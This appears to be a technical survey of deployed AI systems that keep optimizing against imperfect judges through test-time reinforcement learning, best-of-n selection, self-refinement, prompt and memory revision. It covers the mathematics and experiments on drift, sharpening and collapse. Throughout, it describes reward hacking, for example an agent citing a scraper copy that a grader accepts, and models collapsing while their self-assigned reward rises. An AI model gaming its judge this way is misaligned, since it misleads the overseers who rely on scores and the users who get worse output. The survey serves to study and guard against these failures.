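# Risks of AI agents that keep optimizing against a judge after deployment

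## How deployed systems keep optimizing against a judge

A large language model produces text by predicting it one piece at a time, using billions of numerical settings called weights. Developers adjust the weights during training and, for the most capable models, normally stop at release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a user who praises a chatbot's answer doesn't change its weights. This has advantages, since malicious users could easily turn a model racist if it updated on everybody's feedback.

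Some systems keep changing after deployment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes how Cursor retrains Composer, its coding model, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Other systems keep their weights fixed and revise a document or their own standing instructions until a score is high enough. These processes are *adaptive loops*, which repeatedly change a deployed system's outputs, text, memory or weights to raise a score. Many of these systems are agents, meaning models that use tools and memory and take one action after another until they meet a stopping condition. The score comes from a judge, which is often a model itself and makes mistakes. A loop that raises the score may improve the system, or it may only produce results that the judge overrates.

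### A writing agent and its grader

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide for developers who build on Anthropic's models, describes a small loop of this kind. A writing agent drafts a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. A grader, which is a fresh instance of the same model that cannot see the writing agent's reasoning, checks the brief against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The rubric sets a minimum standard for each of seven topics and requires the grader to open every cited page, search for the quoted words and decide whether they support the claim. The first draft failed on two topics because it gave no figure for demand charges (the fees utilities charge for peak power) and took a charging company's net loss from a news article instead of the company's filing with the US securities regulator. The second draft failed because it cited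 a press release on the regulator's site instead of the filing. The third draft passed about thirteen minutes after the loop started.

Here, a *judge* is any grader that produces the score a loop optimizes: a language model with a rubric, a *reward model* (a model trained, usually on human preferences, to score outputs numerically), or the system's own votes or confidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "verifier" for checkers that, unlike judges, are guaranteed to be sound, such as a program that checks formal proofs.

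The number of criteria a draft passes is its *proxy score*. Its *true quality* is how well it does what people wanted, which here is to give a reader a sound picture of the business. *Ground truth* is evidence of true quality from outside the loop, such as a known answer, an expert's rating or a measured result. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an experiment on agents with frozen weights, the ground truth is a correction from outside the agent, which receives the verified sequence of actions once after failing a task. Even this kind of evidence can be wrong. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealization because independent tests and expert reviewers are also imperfect, and asks researchers to state what their independent measure actually measures.

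*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score by exploiting the judge's errors, without a matching gain in true quality. For example, Nowicki and Bhat warn that when a cited page no longer opens, the writing agent may cite a copy on a scraper site, and the grader will pass it unless the rubric forbids the substitution. The agent need not intend to cheat, because a process that keeps whatever scores well will also keep what scores well by mistake. Leniency is a different fault. If a rubric asks only whether the brief covers demand charges, the grader can skim to a paragraph on the subject and approve the first draft, which ends the loop before it has pushed the agent to improve the writing.

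Two further terms concern what happens over many rounds. *Drift* is the gradual movement of a system's behavior away from the version that its developers tested before release. Researchers often measure it by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the new and the old version give to each possible output y:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) · ln(new(y) / old(y))

Drift is measured in nats. A system that used to choose evenly between two answers and now always gives the first has drifted by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Drift is not always harmful, since any useful adaptation also causes it, but harmful drift can go undetected in the scores. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) followed small models through repeated personalization, checked them against a fixed reference set, and found cases of harmful adaptation that the task scores alone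 did not reveal.

*Collapse* is worse, because true quality falls and stays low while the proxy score stays high or rises. The answers often become less varied too. Suppose an operator trained the writing agent every night on the briefs that had passed. After some months, every brief might follow one template that the grader reliably accepts, whatever the subject required.

### Training on the model's own votes

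*Test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) changes the weights. Reinforcement learning is training that makes highly rewarded outputs more probable, and it ordinarily needs an answer key or a reward model. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, do without either:

1. The model receives a question and produces 64 *rollouts*, that is, 64 complete attempts at it.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout and counts them. The most frequent answer becomes the *pseudo-label*, which the procedure treats as correct.
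3. Each rollout that ends in the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1, and every other rollout earns 0.
4. The trainer takes 32 of the rollouts and adjusts the weights so that rewarded rollouts become more probable.
5. The cycle begins again with the changed model. Zuo and colleagues ran 10 episodes of training on a set of 500 mathematics problems and 80 on a smaller, harder set from the AIME competition.

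The procedure brought large gains on several mathematics benchmarks, even though the vote was often wrong. On the AIME problems, the pseudo-label was initially correct only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "Lucky Hit". When a weak model's wrong answers vary widely, most of them also differ from the wrong pseudo-label, so they correctly receive a reward of 0.

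Training can reinforce a wrong answer even when most rewards are correct, so the 92% figure should be read with care. Suppose 11 of the 64 rollouts on a question agree on a wrong answer, 3 are right, and the other 50 are spread across other wrong answers. The rewards are correct for those 50 rollouts, or 78% of the total. But all 11 positive rewards go to the same wrong answer and the 3 correct rollouts get nothing, so the update makes the error more probable on that question.

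Composer's loop is similar, but its judge is users' reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current version, converts the reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse.

### Revising drafts, instructions and memory

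In *self-refinement*, the model's weights stay fixed. The model writes a draft, a judge scores it and gives feedback, and the model revises it. This repeats until the draft passes or the maximum number of rounds is reached. The brief on charging stations is an ordinary example. Anthropic's platform allows three rounds by default and at most twenty.

Prompt revision applies the same cycle to the standing instructions, or prompt, that a system reads before every task. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes such a loop from production use in contract review, compliance and the assessment of code. A coordinating agent runs the current prompt on a suite of test cases. One model diagnoses the failures and a second drafts a small edit to the prompt. Mechanical checks come next, and then a third model grades the edit against a rubric. If the edit passes both, the coordinating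 agent applies it and runs the training cases again. Writing S for the prompt, p for the edit and R for the share of cases passed, the new prompt stays only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

Otherwise the loop tries a repair, with at most three attempts, and then restores the last good prompt.

Deployed systems can also revise an agent's memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a scheduled process called dreaming, which runs between tasks, reviews the agent's past sessions and reorganizes its stored notes. Developers can let the changes take effect automatically or require a person to review them first.

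### Picking among candidates

*Best-of-n* is the simplest of the loops. The system samples n answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. Step-by-step search uses the judge before the answer is complete. The system samples several possible next steps, a reward model for partial work scores each one, and the search continues from the highest-scoring step.

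Both methods can return only outputs that the model could have produced by itself, but they can make rare outputs common. If 1% of the model's answers contain a flaw that leads the judge to wrongly rank them above all others, best-of-100 returns a flawed answer 63% of the time.

### What lasts, and what an operator can undo

Wahi compares weights, text and selection as three ways to change a system's output under the same imperfect score. The differences between them matter most to whoever has to find and reverse an error.

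| | Weights | Text | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model itself | A draft, or the instructions and memory the model reads | Which sampled answer the user receives |
| What persists to the next user | The new version, if the operator serves it | Nothing from a single redraft; revised instructions and shared memory stay | Only the judge and the selection rule |
| What people can inspect | Logged rollouts and rewards; the weights are available but hard to interpret | Every word added or removed | The candidates and their scores |
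| What operators can roll back | The weights, to a saved earlier version | The text, to an earlier version | The judge or the number of samples |

Text looks like the safest part of a deployed system to revise, and Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that teams will adopt revisions of memory and instructions first because they are comparatively cheap, inspectable and reversible. But even a readable edit can have unforeseeable effects. A single line may alter the system's behavior on thousands of inputs, and limiting the size of each edit does not limit the combined effect of many. Shared text can also spread errors. Chen and colleagues observe that an operator can roll back a bad weight update, while a corrupted skill (a stored procedure that agents load when they need it) spreads through any library that agents share.

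Wahi declines to rank the three methods by danger, which seems right, because the danger depends on where the judge's errors lie and which of them a given method reaches. Real systems also combine the methods. A revised prompt can make an exploit more common, best-of-n then selects answers that use it, and if the operator trains on those answers, the model learns the exploit. Someone who examined only the training step would miss where the exploit came from.

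### Fixed judges and moving judges

The loops also differ in whether the system and the judge change over time. In a single best-of-n call, a fixed judge picks from a fixed model's answers, and nothing carries over to the next call. When a system adapts repeatedly to a fixed judge, the judge rewards the same error in every round, and each round builds on the one before. In a third kind of loop, the judge changes along with the system.

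TTRL belongs to this third arrangement because the model being trained also casts the votes. Zuo and colleagues consider this a strength because a better model casts better votes, which give it better labels to train on. But worse votes can also produce worse labels, and once the rollouts agree on a wrong answer, the vote gives no sign of the error.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared a model that judged its own work with one graded by a separate, frozen judge. A small language model worked through 30 tasks a day, many of them on a simulated shopping site, and every night a training run updated a small set of added weights on the attempts the judge had accepted. When the model judged itself, its performance improved and then declined. The frozen judge, which the working model could not alter, based its verdicts on the simulated user's reaction to each attempt. One version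 of it mistook polite thanks for a failed attempt as a sign of success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A stricter version kept four of five runs close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of self-judging, even though the accepted attempts still contained few failures. Freezing the judge therefore prevents the system from corrupting its own standard, but it doesn't correct errors the judge had from the start or make up for a shortage of good examples.

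People can also change the judge deliberately. *G-CAST* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent on Alibaba's wholesale platform whose tools grew from 4 to 23 over four periods. A reward written for the early tools could fail to penalize misuse of the later ones, or could penalize a correct new procedure. The system therefore keeps numbered versions of the reward, tests each revision on known cases and old records before training with it, and returns to the last accepted reward and model if the revision fails. Whether a judge is changed deliberately or shifts as a by-product of training, scores from different months may not measure the same thing.

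### The case for adapting after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* against freezing deployed systems, which is one way an operator might respond to these hazards. They call the usual practice "train-then-fix", in which developers train a system, freeze it, watch its performance decline and eventually train it again. In their view, freezing is fine for a checkers program that has provably solved checkers. But most systems work in settings too complex for any finite training to cover, and those settings change in four ways. The system's own actions alter them, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. Outside conditions change with seasons, markets and wear. Goals change because laws and priorities do. Situations also come up that were not in the training. A frozen system therefore gets worse relative to its setting even though the system itself hasn't changed.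 If a signal of performance keeps arriving, Behdin and colleagues see little justification for ignoring it.

Another reason is the scarcity of labels. Zuo and colleagues point out that new and harder questions appear faster than people can write answer keys. For a small model on a phone, Kongsilp gives privacy as a reason, because central retraining would require the user's interactions to leave the device.

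Behdin and colleagues give two commercial examples. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders began learning online in 2021, after Lyft tested it by switching between the old and new methods in live operation. It enabled millions of additional rides a year and brought in over $30 million in additional annual revenue. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, went through a new cycle of deployment and data collection every two hours or less. The cycle is short because each update must go out to users before the next can begin; Cursor explains that its training calculation needs suggestions from the current model. Trained this way, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

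The Lyft figures are better evidence than Cursor Tab's higher acceptance rate. Cursor Tab's training rewards acceptance, so the higher rate shows that the loop raised its proxy score. Programmers probably also found the suggestions more useful, but the rate alone doesn't prove it.

The obvious objection to continuous updating is safety. Developers can test a fixed system thoroughly and catalog its failures, but a system that updates every few hours keeps changing after they test it. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed system in a changing world either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback version for when the learner goes wrong. Their argument shows that freezing a system has risks, but whether unattended updating is less risky depends, as they acknowledge, on having a signal that can be trusted. They count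 acceptance rates among the reliable signals. Kongsilp's results suggest that this condition is hard to meet. In a second test, simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed their task. The frozen judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it accepted for training were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent.

### Proofs, experiments and field reports

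Knowledge about adaptive loops comes from proofs, controlled experiments and field reports, which support different conclusions. A proof establishes what must follow from its assumptions. For instance, mathematicians can bound how far best-of-n moves a model's outputs under any judge, but they can't determine from that bound whether a particular judge's errors lie within that distance. Controlled experiments can identify causes, because the researcher keeps the correct answers out of the loop and varies one thing at a time. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated lives with the same tasks and training budget and mainly varied the judge, so there is good reason to blame the judge when a run fails. But the models were tiny by current standards and the users were simulated, so the rate of decay may not carry over to larger systems. Field reports can show that something happened in real use, which laboratory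 studies cannot, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Wahi's production report draws on ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases, with pass rates from single runs. Only one suite had numerical quality scores, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of its 54 items. Companies also choose what to publish about their own systems, and outsiders see the least of the most advanced loops.

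## What the mathematics says about optimizing an imperfect judge

The mathematics is most complete for best-of-n, where it gives exact limits on how far selection can move a system's behavior and simple conditions under which more selection makes the answers worse. Theorems about training require stronger assumptions, especially when the model produces its own rewards, and deployed agents violate many of those assumptions.

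### How far selection moves a system

Best-of-n uses only the judge's ranking, so an answer's percentile is all that matters about its score. Call the percentile u: the share of the model's ordinary answers that the judge scores lower. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of n independent samples lands below u only if all n samples do, which has probability u^n, so the winner's probability density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence from the original model is the average logarithm of this density among winners. Since ln u averages −1/n among winners,

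KL(best-of-n ‖ model) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula is exact if the judge never gives two answers the same score. Otherwise it is an upper bound, a result Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues (2025). For example, if the highest-scoring answer makes up one in 200 of the model's ordinary outputs, even unlimited selection moves the system by at most ln 200, or 5.3 nats.

| Samples (n) | Largest possible drift, in nats | Chance that the samples include a flaw found in 1% of answers |
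|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% |

Drift grows slowly with n, but a little drift can make an exploit common. The last column is 1 − 0.99^n, the chance that at least one sample contains the flaw, so the judge could choose it. If the judge only mildly overrates the flaw, it may still choose a good answer. Selection can make an answer at most n times as common, because the judge can only choose from the n samples. For example, a one-in-a-million exploit remains rare at n = 100.

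These limits apply to a single choice among independent samples from a fixed model. An agent that chooses among candidates at every step of a task can drift much further, because the drift from each step adds up. Ten steps with 16 candidates each allow about 18 nats of drift, compared with 1.8 for one choice among 16 finished answers. The maximum increase in an exploit's frequency rises from 16-fold to 16^10-fold, or about a trillion-fold.

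Training on the winners has a similar effect. Suppose an operator trains a model until it exactly reproduces the winners of best-of-n, and then applies best-of-n to the new model with the same judge. Each answer from the new model scores below the original model's u-quantile with probability u^n, so the best of n answers does so with probability u^(n²). The operator has in effect chosen the best of n² samples from the original model. Three rounds of selection with n = 16 are equivalent to choosing the best of 4,096 original samples.

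### When more selection makes answers worse

Whether this drift does harm depends on the true quality of the answers near the top of the judge's ranking. Wahi works through an example with five possible answers, in which both scores and true quality run from 0 to 1. The best answer has a true quality of 0.9, makes up 16% of the model's output and receives a score of 0.80. The judge overrates two rarer answers. One has a true quality of 0.4, makes up 3.5% of the output and scores 0.92. The other is nearly worthless, with a true quality of 0.1, but it scores a perfect 1.00 and makes up 0.5% of the output. The average results of best-of-n follow directly from these numbers:

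| Samples (n) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With up to eight samples, picking the answer the judge scores highest mostly filters out common poor answers. With more samples, it increasingly picks answers the judge overrates. The score keeps rising, but by 100 samples the user would do better with a single random answer.

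Economists know this pattern from auctions as the winner's curse: the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to prove when it must occur. They assume that the judge's scores have no ties, that true quality has a finite range, and that more selection steadily shifts probability toward higher percentiles, as best-of-n does. From this they conclude that average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows. Which of four curves it follows depends on how true quality changes at the two ends of the judge's ranking:

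| True quality at the bottom of the ranking | True quality at the top of the ranking | Effect of more selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Steady improvement |
| Rises with the score | Falls with the score | Improvement, then decline ("reward hacking") |
| Falls with the score | Rises with the score | Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
| Falls with the score | Falls with the score | Decline from the start |

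The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose true quality is 1 in the bottom half of the judge's ranking, 0 from there to the 90th percentile, 1 from the 90th to the 99th, and 0 in the top 1%. This meets the theorem's conditions, and average true quality under best-of-n is

0.5^n + 0.99^n − 0.9^n

This falls from 0.59 with one sample to 0.37 with three, climbs to 0.71 with 25, and falls back to 0.37 with 100. The proof fails because it applies a rule for counting sign changes to a function that changes with n. For best-of-n, the claim of a single turning point does hold if true quality has only one peak or one dip across the ranking.

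The top of the ranking is a more reliable guide to the curve's shape than the bottom. If true quality is falling as the score approaches its maximum, more selection must eventually lower average true quality, however many times the curve changes direction first. The start of the curve depends on the whole ranking, not just the bottom, because going from one sample to two changes average true quality by exactly twice the covariance between an answer's percentile and its true quality. A judge that is right overall, in the sense that this covariance is positive, will therefore improve the answers at first, even if it is badly wrong at the top.

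Developers rarely see many of the answers that a judge scores highest. The winner of 100 samples is on average at the 99th percentile, and 1,000 ordinary answers contain only about ten from the highest 1%. A judge can therefore agree with human raters on nearly all of those 1,000 answers and still be unreliable on the kind that best-of-100 tends to select. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure finds the best number of samples, n, but it needs a separate measure of true quality.

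Agents also handle many kinds of task, and the single-peak condition is unlikely to hold across all of them. Selection might improve arithmetic answers up to 1,000 samples but start to make written advice worse after five. No single n would then suit both tasks, and their average quality could switch between rising and falling more than once as n increases.

### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in a judge don't affect which answer is selected. If a judge adds 0.2 to every score, the ranking stays the same and best-of-n returns the same answers. Wahi uses this case to show that an inaccurate score doesn't by itself lead to reward hacking. The added amount can even differ from question to question, because best-of-n compares only answers to the same question.

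The same is true of a common form of training, in which the trainer maximizes the average score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the old model. For a given question, the ideal solution is

new(y) = old(y) · exp(score(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every term, and therefore Z, by exp(c/β), so the constant cancels.

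A constant error can still do harm in a loop that stops at a pass mark, because a lenient grader approves drafts too early even if it ranks them correctly.

The formula also shows that selection is close to idealized training. Khalaf and colleagues analyzed a version of best-of-n that draws the number of samples at random. When judges' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this version comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal solution with the same average score. Idealized training against a fixed judge should therefore produce nearly the same curves as selection. Real training may behave differently, because it only approximates the ideal solution and an update for one question also changes the answers to others.

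### What a limit on drift guarantees

Limiting drift is an obvious safeguard, and Wahi shows how much protection it gives. Let the judge's error on an answer be its score minus its true quality, and let M be the distance between the lowest and highest possible errors. Then

change in average error ≤ M · √(KL/2)

The proof has two steps. First, when a system's behavior changes, the average of any quantity with range M changes by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new versions give to the same set of outcomes. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2).

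A drift of 0.02 nats can therefore change the average error by at most 0.1 M, best-of-2 by at most 0.31 M, and best-of-16 by at most 0.96 M. From 20 samples on, the bound exceeds M and is uninformative, because the average error can never change by more than M, its full range. A more exact calculation lowers the maximum for best-of-16 only to 0.78 M. The bound is useful only when the drift is a small fraction of a nat. It also limits only additional error, so a judge that already overrated the original system may continue to do so.

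A larger drift can lead to less exploitation than a smaller one, because the size of the drift only limits how much harm is possible, while the actual harm depends on which answers become more common. Wahi imagines a model that gives three equally likely answers, all worthless, and a judge that wrongly gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. A drift of 0.28 nats toward the first answer lowers the judge's average error from 0.33 to 0.15. A drift of 0.013 nats that makes the second answer more common raises the error from 0.33 to 0.40.

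To use the bound, an operator has to measure drift in the system's behavior rather than the length of a prompt edit. The bound also compares the old and new versions on the same mix of tasks, whereas a deployed agent's users and tasks change. Finally, average drift can be small even when behavior on a rare kind of task has changed completely. If an agent now always gives an answer that it used to give 0.1% of the time on one task in 1,000, and otherwise behaves as before, its average drift is only 0.007 nats.

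### Rewarding the majority

In the results so far, the judge is separate from the model. In TTRL, the model's own votes provide the reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that such training leads to *sharpening*, which concentrates probability on answers the model already favored. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

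The derivation starts from the ideal training solution above. Let p be the probability that a rollout ends in the majority answer. Each of those rollouts earns a reward of 1, so a full update multiplies its probability by e^(1/β) before rescaling:

new p = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. With β = 1, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. If that answer is wrong and the correct one started at 0.35, the same three updates reduce the correct answer's probability to 0.04.

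He and colleagues prove that p approaches 1 if the updates continue. In the limit, every rollout ends in the answer that held the majority at the start, although the model may still reach that answer by different routes. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. The majority answer never changes during training.
2. Every update makes at least some minimum amount of progress toward the full update.
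3. The penalty measures each update's drift from the model as it stood just before that update.

The theorem shows that once p is close to 1, each full update multiplies the remaining probability, 1 − p, by e^(−1/β). A real training step covers only part of the distance of a full update, so p approaches the same limit more slowly. With β = 1, a full update removes about 63% of what remains, while a step that goes a tenth of the way removes about 6%.

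He and colleagues checked the prediction by training a small model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. At the first step, the most common answer to each problem had between 7% and 15% of the rollouts. That answer stayed in the lead throughout, and by the fiftieth step it had more than 98%. An answer therefore needs only a small lead to take over.

Sharpening explains how training on votes can greatly improve accuracy without providing any new information. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60% of questions, and the model gives that answer with probability 0.4. On the other 40%, it gives the right answer with probability 0.2. A single rollout is then right 32% of the time. After complete sharpening, the model always gives its most common answer, so it is right 60% of the time. But on the other 40% of questions, where it used to be right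 a fifth of the time, it is now always wrong.

The third assumption gives operators some control. If the trainer always measures the penalty from the original model, the ideal solution in the example stays at 0.64 no matter how many updates follow. The updates compound only if the reference point moves with the model, as it does when an operator trains each release from the last one and measures drift only between neighboring releases.

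A deployed agent is likely to violate the first assumption. When two answers are almost equally common and the system samples only eight rollouts, the majority can change from one update to the next, and chance early in training can decide which answer takes over. Many agent tasks also have no short final answer that a program can count. He and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards based on the model's confidence, which don't require votes, but the theorem still treats each question separately. In their longer training runs, where accuracy rose and later fell, they trained a single set of weights on thousands of questions.

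### Why more votes don't correct a wrong majority

If wrong majorities are the problem, an operator might hope to fix it by sampling more votes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show when this works. They consider questions with two possible answers and independent rollouts from a fixed model, and they separate two reasons why a pseudo-label may be wrong:

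- The model may favor the wrong answer, so that even an unlimited number of votes would elect it. Let B be 1 if this is the case and 0 if not.
- The sample may be unlucky, so that its majority differs from the one an unlimited number of votes would give. Let V be the probability of this.

The probability that the pseudo-label is wrong is then

(1 − B) · V + B · (1 − V)

When the model favors the right answer, the label is wrong only if the sample is unlucky. When the model favors the wrong answer, the label is *right* only if the sample is unlucky. More votes make bad luck rarer, which helps on the first kind of question and hurts on the second. If m is the number of votes and ρ is the probability that a single rollout is right, then

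V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

For 65 votes and ρ = 0.6, the exponent is −1.3, so the pseudo-label is wrong at most 27% of the time. For ρ = 0.4, the exponent is the same, but the pseudo-label is wrong at least 73% of the time. These bounds are loose, as the actual error rates are about 5% and 95%. A single rollout on the harder question, where ρ = 0.4, would be wrong only 60% of the time, so voting makes the label considerably worse.

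Averaged over many questions, the share of wrong labels approaches the share of questions on which the model favors the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues bound the true error of a model trained on these labels by a sum of terms. Some of these terms shrink as the data or the number of votes grows, but one of them, the share of questions with a wrong majority, does not.

An operator also cannot find those questions by studying the votes. If the model is right with probability 0.6 on one question and 0.4 on another, both produce votes that split about 60 to 40, and the operator cannot tell them apart from the counts. Wang and colleagues call this bias "generally unidentifiable" without outside supervision, and they designed their training method to reduce only the effects of unlucky samples. In one of their runs, a small model trained on problems from the 2025 AIME with pseudo-labels that were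 almost all wrong. Agreement among its rollouts climbed toward 100% while its accuracy fell to zero.

Real questions often have more than two possible answers. An answer can then win with far less than half the votes, whether it is right or wrong. In the earlier example, 11 of 64 rollouts were enough for a wrong answer to win. The exact bound no longer applies, but adding votes still makes the model's most common answer more likely to win.

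Shared information is a bigger problem for agents. If an agent makes 65 attempts at a task and reads the same mistaken note from its memory each time, it may repeat the mistake in most of them. Their agreement reflects one source, so further attempts using the same note will only make the wrong majority more certain. Outside evidence about even a modest sample of tasks, such as a known answer or an expert's rating, would show how often this happens.

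### Many questions, one set of weights

Some models end up giving the same answer to every question, and this tends to happen when the training set is large. Sharpening one question at a time doesn't explain either observation. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that the questions influence one another through the weights they share.

Ding's basic model has N questions, each with the same two possible answers, A and B. Half of the questions initially lean toward A and half toward B, all with equal confidence. Each question has its own parameter, and one further parameter moves every question toward the same answer. In a language model, the shared parameter might correspond to a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. Writing zᵢ for the log-odds of answer A on question i, uᵢ for the question's own parameter, v for the shared one and λ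 for the strength of its influence,

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

At each visit to a question, the system samples three answers and rewards those in the majority. If p is the probability of the favored answer, the average push toward it is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is zero when the question is evenly balanced, grows until p reaches about 0.79, and then shrinks as the question becomes settled.

This shape can turn a small shared error into a large one. Suppose chance moves every question slightly toward A. Questions that lean toward A become more confident, and as long as their confidence is below 79%, they push harder toward A. Questions that lean toward B become less confident and push less hard toward B. The total push now favors A, which moves the shared parameter further toward A. Once the questions are more than 79% confident, the effect reverses and the error shrinks.

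The outcome is a race. Training has to settle the individual questions before the shared error grows large enough to overturn half of them. Each question's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training, while the shared parameter receives a contribution from every question. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle, and the shared error has more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of questions, above which collapse becomes likely:

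critical N ≈ C / (λ² · ln(F_max / F_start))

F_max is the largest possible push, about 0.096, and F_start is the push at the initial level of confidence. C depends weakly on the random noise that starts the process and was about 2.64 in Ding's simulations.

For λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, F_start is about 0.058, the logarithm is 0.514, and the formula gives a critical size of about 514 questions, compared with 536 from a fit to the simulations. In these simulations, the initially favored answer was correct on 80% of questions. When a run collapsed, the reward the system gave itself rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

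The critical size is very sensitive to initial confidence. It rose from 189 questions at a starting confidence of 54% to 8,740 at 75%. Above 79%, the preferred answer did not change for any question in any run, even when Ding trained up to ten times longer. Doubling λ cuts the critical size to about a quarter. Batch size matters much less. Increasing it sixteenfold at a fixed step size roughly doubled the critical size. Ding's simulations agree well with the theory, but they use the same simple model from which Ding derived it.

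Ding ran a harder test on real networks, training small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In 924 runs with different designs, levels of confidence and training-set sizes, the networks first learned from some correct labels and then trained on their own majority votes. One design, which canceled any change that moved all answers in the same direction, collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding put a strong shared influence back into this design, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause collapse, because Ding removed and restored the supposed cause while keeping the rest of the network the same.

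The numerical predictions were much less successful. Ding measured each network before the self-training began and used the results to estimate its risk of collapse. The average predicted probability was 46%, but 71% of the runs collapsed. Ding also checked whether the theory correctly predicted if most runs would collapse for each combination of network and training-set size. It was right for 71% of the combinations, while predicting collapse every time would have been right for 73%. The estimates ranked the runs fairly well by risk but usually underestimated that risk. For one network, the theory predicted essentially no growth of a shared error, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

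One reason is that the influence of questions on one another changes during training. When a network learns to be more confident about one question, its existing preferences on others can also strengthen, which protects against collapse. In one case, this protective influence fell from 0.42 to 0.07 of a question's influence on itself during the first pass through the data. But such changes were small in the ordinary networks and don't explain why those networks collapsed more often than predicted.

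Ding also tested a remedy that rewards the system for balancing the two answers across all questions. Without this reward, seven of eight runs ended with nearly the same answer everywhere. With a sufficiently strong reward, none of 24 did, as the theory had predicted. But accuracy still fell to about chance, because the networks had settled on arbitrary rules that happened to divide the questions evenly. A balanced mix of answers is therefore weak evidence that a system is still answering correctly.

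Operators can't treat the critical size as a safety limit. Ding did not test any pretrained language models, and the formula assumes that the system repeatedly answers a fixed set of questions, each with two possible answers. A deployed agent receives a stream of new tasks, often sees each one only once, and chooses among many possible actions, so it is unclear what N should be. More generally, testing a self-training loop on a small set of tasks may not show how it will behave on a larger one.

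## Experiments on models that train on their own consensus

The first experiments with TTRL on pretrained language models clearly succeeded. Zuo and colleagues used four sets of questions: 30 difficult problems from the 2024 AIME competition, 83 easier ones from the AMC competitions, the 500 problems of MATH-500, and the 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science of GPQA-Diamond. They trained each model on one set at a time, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers before and after training. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

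| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
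| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

TTRL also helped a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length. That model, DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME.

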